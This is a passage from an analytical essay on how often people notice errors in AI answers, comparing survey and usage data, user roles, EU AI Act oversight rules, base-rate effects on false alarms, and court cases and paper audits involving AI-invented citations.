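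Nobody knows which of Claude's answers were wrong, so these percentages don't measure the share of flaws that users caught. A user who questions sound reasoning counts the same as one who has found a real flaw. Anthropic also acknowledges that users may check claims against their own knowledge, or test a result elsewhere, without saying so in the conversation.

### Why 75% and 9% can both be true

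The survey and the records disagree less than they seem to, because the survey counts people and the records count conversations. If three quarters of users each checked one conversation in eight, and no one else checked any, about 9% of conversations would contain a check. Those users could still truthfully say that they check "sometimes".

The 13% who say they always check are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's finding. If they all checked inside the chat and used chatbots about as much as other people, they alone would account for more checking than Anthropic found. Many of them probably check elsewhere. A quarter of the 890 respondents said they compare answers with other sources, often through a search engine, and conversation logs don't record this. Some respondents may also have exaggerated, and the survey, from May 2025, sampled a different population from Claude's users in January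 2026.

The objection is therefore weaker than it appears. Most users do believe that AI makes mistakes, but they don't seem to check the typical answer, at least where anyone can observe it. They don't have the belief in mind as they read, so they are more like Ines than Omar.

Another finding from the survey supports the spontaneous condition more directly. About 11% of respondents said they check a result when it looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. These people won't look up the cooking time unless "fewer minutes" already seems wrong to them, so a test that starts by telling them to search skips the step of noticing a problem unprompted. Kelley and colleagues also see a risk that people who wait for something suspicious won't check an answer if its only errors are hard to spot.

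Other people's reasons for not checking would still apply after a warning. They used AI only for unimportant things, had come to trust it over time, or felt that checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. This last reason is quite sensible when the consequences of a mistake are minor, such as undercooked pasta.

Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the words they liked or disliked in some sample notices. "Verify the results" drew about four favourable marks for every unfavourable one. "But AI can make mistakes" drew about 1.5, so people still favoured it on balance. The researchers advise against vague, repeated warnings about mistakes, but the exercise measured what people want to read, not what helps them find errors. Most of the researchers work for Google, which has to put such notices on its own products.

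Some respondents asked how often AI is wrong, which categories of answer are more reliable, and how to check answers quickly. In the terms used here, they had received a general forewarning and were asking for a specific one.

### Four roles

Whether Ines or Omar is the better model depends on who is relying on the AI and what for.

| Role | Goal | What the person has heard about errors | Closest condition |
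|---|---|---|---|
| Casual asker | Get something done | A standing notice, usually ignored | Spontaneous detection, with the notice left in place |
| Learner | Understand a subject or finish an assignment | The notice, perhaps a teacher's warning | Spontaneous detection or a general forewarning |
| Professional who signs off AI drafts | Finish the work and answer for it | Training or office rules, perhaps known weak points | Officially a directed search, often closer to forewarned use |
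| Paid evaluator | Find faults | That faults are likely, and often of what kind | Directed search with a specific forewarning |

The argument for the spontaneous condition applies best to people who use AI casually. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the airline's chatbot misled a customer. The tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Telling people to search for flaws would have been a strange way to predict what the customer would do, because he was trying to arrange travel and had no reason to audit the airline.

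A learner also has a goal other than finding errors, and in the experiment with the statistics chatbot, learners seldom reported the errors they met, even with a button for reporting them and a bonus. Unlike other users, she often lacks the knowledge to find the error at all, so whether she is forewarned matters less than whether she opens another source. A test should let her do that and should ask her later what she believes, because the harm comes from continuing to believe the error. If her teacher has told the class to look for a mistake in each AI answer, she is doing a directed search, and the detection rate will apply only to classes with that exercise.

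The professional is the hardest to match to a condition. Reviewing the draft is part of her job, which gives her a reason to search for errors, and she knows that drafts can be wrong. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents always checked "as I am responsible for the results", and another said that company policy required it. But she also has to finish the day's work, and she finishes sooner if the draft needs no changes. Most physicians in the simulation described earlier left errors in the replies they sent. How carefully a professional checks a draft before signing it depends on her workload, so a test that gives her one draft and a quiet room will overestimate what she catches at work.

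Anthropic's records weakly suggest that users scrutinize finished-looking work less. When Claude produced a document, code or a similar item, users gave more detailed instructions at the start but checked facts in 5.5% of conversations, compared with 9.2% otherwise. They may have assumed that a polished draft was correct, or they may have checked the work in ways Anthropic couldn't see, such as running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

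Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers this role for systems the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring and credit decisions. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits, override their output, and stay aware of their own possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

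Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is an unusual kind of forewarning because it concerns their own habits instead of the system's errors. It gives them a reason to be careful but doesn't tell them where to look. Requiring that they can understand the system's limits is closer to a specific forewarning, which has worked better in experiments. Neither requirement tests whether overseers detect flaws, so an overseer could pass a quiz on automation bias and still approve every faulty recommendation.

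A spontaneous test would be unrealistic for a paid evaluator. Someone hired to find faults before a product launch knows that she is looking for them and usually has a list of typical ones, so her results show what a determined search can find. A company that cited those results as evidence of what customers will notice would be making the error that the original argument warns against. It would make the reverse error if it judged its evaluators by Ines's performance.

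### When errors are rare

Even a test that reproduces the reader's usual goal and beliefs can mislead if it contains too many errors. In several of the experiments described earlier, half or two thirds of the AI's answers were wrong. Most users presumably encounter a much lower error rate, or they would stop using the system.

AI has no single error rate, because the rate depends on the system, the question and what counts as an error. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that look up their sources still produced false content at rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures are old for this field. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* reports a non-peer-reviewed analysis of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, in which the newer models almost never attributed information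 to nonexistent academic sources. But people don't always use the newest model, and a model that cites only real sources can still misdescribe them.

For the sake of illustration, suppose that 30 of 1,000 explanations contain an error, and apply the invented rates from the first section:

| Readers (invented figures) | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound explanations wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
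|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 6 of 30 | 24 | about 39 of 970 | 13% |
| Warned | 13 or 14 of 30 | 16 or 17 | about 272 of 970 | 5% |
| Searching | 18 of 30 | 12 | 291 of 970 | 6% |

Searching readers still catch the most errors, but 19 out of every 20 flags from the warned readers are false alarms. The price of each extra catch follows from the rates and the prevalence:

> extra false alarms per extra error caught = (rise in false-alarm rate ÷ rise in hit rate) × (1 − error prevalence) ÷ error prevalence

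For the warning, this is (0.24 ÷ 0.25) × (0.97 ÷ 0.03), or about 31 sound statements looked up for each additional error caught. In the earlier calculation, which had the same readers but 100 flawed explanations out of 1,000, the figure was just under nine. If half were flawed, it would be about one. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong can therefore make a warning seem to require much less checking per error than it does in ordinary use. A physician who has to look up 31 sound statements to catch one more error may reasonably stop checking.

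When flaws are very rare, a check needs an extremely low false-alarm rate to work. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) describes an automatic tool that achieved this. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University used it to compare 21.6 million references in 500,000 scientific papers with publication databases. Two experts examined a random 400 of the 1,135 references it flagged and confirmed 85.8% as fictitious. If the rest were similar, the tool raised about 160 false alarms, or one for every 134,000 references. A human reader who wrongly doubted 1% of sound references would have raised about 216,000. The tool can be this selective because it can look for a matching record of each reference in a database, but most sentences in an explanation have no such record.

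### Why the rates would move

The table assumes that each group's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay fixed, but real readers' rates would change. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for target objects in cluttered images, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. People missed a much larger share of the targets when few of the images contained one. Someone who searches image after image and finds nothing tends to give up sooner on the next.

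These people knew what they were looking for and had nothing else to do, so rarity can weaken even a directed search. If explanations work the same way, readers who meet few errors will catch a smaller share of them and also raise fewer false alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the searching readers' hit rate fell from 60% to 35% and their false-alarm rate from 30% to 8%. They would catch 10 or 11 of the 30 errors instead of 18, but raise only about 78 false alarms instead of 291. Their discernment would fall only from 30 points to 27. The table may therefore overstate both the benefit of searching and the number of false alarms it produces.

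Readers also have to judge from experience how common errors are, and they can count only the errors they notice. If an assistant makes 30 errors in 1,000 explanations and an unwarned reader catches 6, its error rate will seem to her to be 0.6% instead of 3%, which gives her a reason to check even less.

Showing each person a single explanation, as recommended earlier, can't teach them that errors are rare. As a compromise, a researcher could show each person many sound answers, then one flawed one, and only then ask about errors. This would be slow and expensive, because hundreds of people would each have to read dozens of answers to supply one useful observation, but it would resemble Ines's situation more closely than any design described so far.

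### Invented citations in court

Court cases are a rare record of people relying on flawed AI output when something is at stake. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the HEC Paris business school, began collecting such cases in April 2025. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system invented, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed.

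The list has grown quickly. It had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,434 on 14 May 2026, the count that Blanchard and colleagues cite. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, published on 23 November 2026, gives 2,334.

However, the number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, but some of it may be due to cases being added to the database late. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 940 of its 2,334 decisions date from before 2026, about 230 more than it contained at the end of 2025. The counts for recent quarters may rise in the same way.

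Most of the people in the database were not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026. Of these, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. The barrister Matthew Lee's British list also includes suspected cases, and by his provisional count, 64 of its 100 entries concern people without a lawyer (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He warns that such figures don't show which group makes more errors, since nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

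Of the four roles, people who represent themselves in court are closest to the casual asker, though they have a great deal to lose. They want to win their case and may not know that a chatbot can invent precedents. Lawyers fit the role of the professional who signs off drafts. They have a duty to check, and after the news in 2023, most of them almost certainly know about invented cases.

Some lawyers had a warning about their own work. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer in Alabama who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again, and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Learning of the first error gave him a specific forewarning. He evidently also had the means to check the new citations, since a search in a legal database would have exposed the errors, but he seems not to have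 done so.

Judges have signed flawed drafts too, although a judge's signature is supposed to be the last check on a document. In October 2026 a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge after an order in the case turned out to contain a nonexistent decision, invented passages of legislation and statements from fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that, according to the judge's court, the draft should never have been issued.

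Such cases show that professional duty and repeated warnings don't always lead people to check. They can't show how often people check, because the database records only errors that somebody caught after filing. It leaves out lawyers who deleted a fake case before filing, as well as fake cases that nobody has noticed yet. The hit rate is therefore zero for the filers, who all missed the invented citations or let them through, and 100% for the courts and opposing lawyers who exposed them.

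Charlotin concludes that invented material is not a major problem, telling Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Lee, who had expected better technology to solve the problem by now, still considers it significant. The lists can't settle this disagreement. They are also more likely to include invented cases than misdescriptions of real ones, because anyone can look up a case name and find that the case doesn't exist, but noticing that a brief misdescribes a case requires reading the case. If AI systems invent fewer cases and misdescribe more real ones, the count could fall while the number of uncaught errors rises.

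The audits of scientific references are better evidence because the researchers looked for errors and knew how many papers they had examined. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that Topaz's team found fake references in one of every 435 papers from the first three months of 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023. In a separate study of medical and life sciences papers, the Columbia researchers found them in one of every 277 from the first seven weeks of the year. The papers' authors and reviewers had missed these references. The audits can't prove that AI produced them, and they don't show how many other fake references people removed before publication.

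A court could run a similar audit by picking filings at random and looking up every citation, which would show how many invented cases nobody notices. To learn how many its lawyers catch, a law firm would need to keep its AI drafts and compare them with the filed versions.
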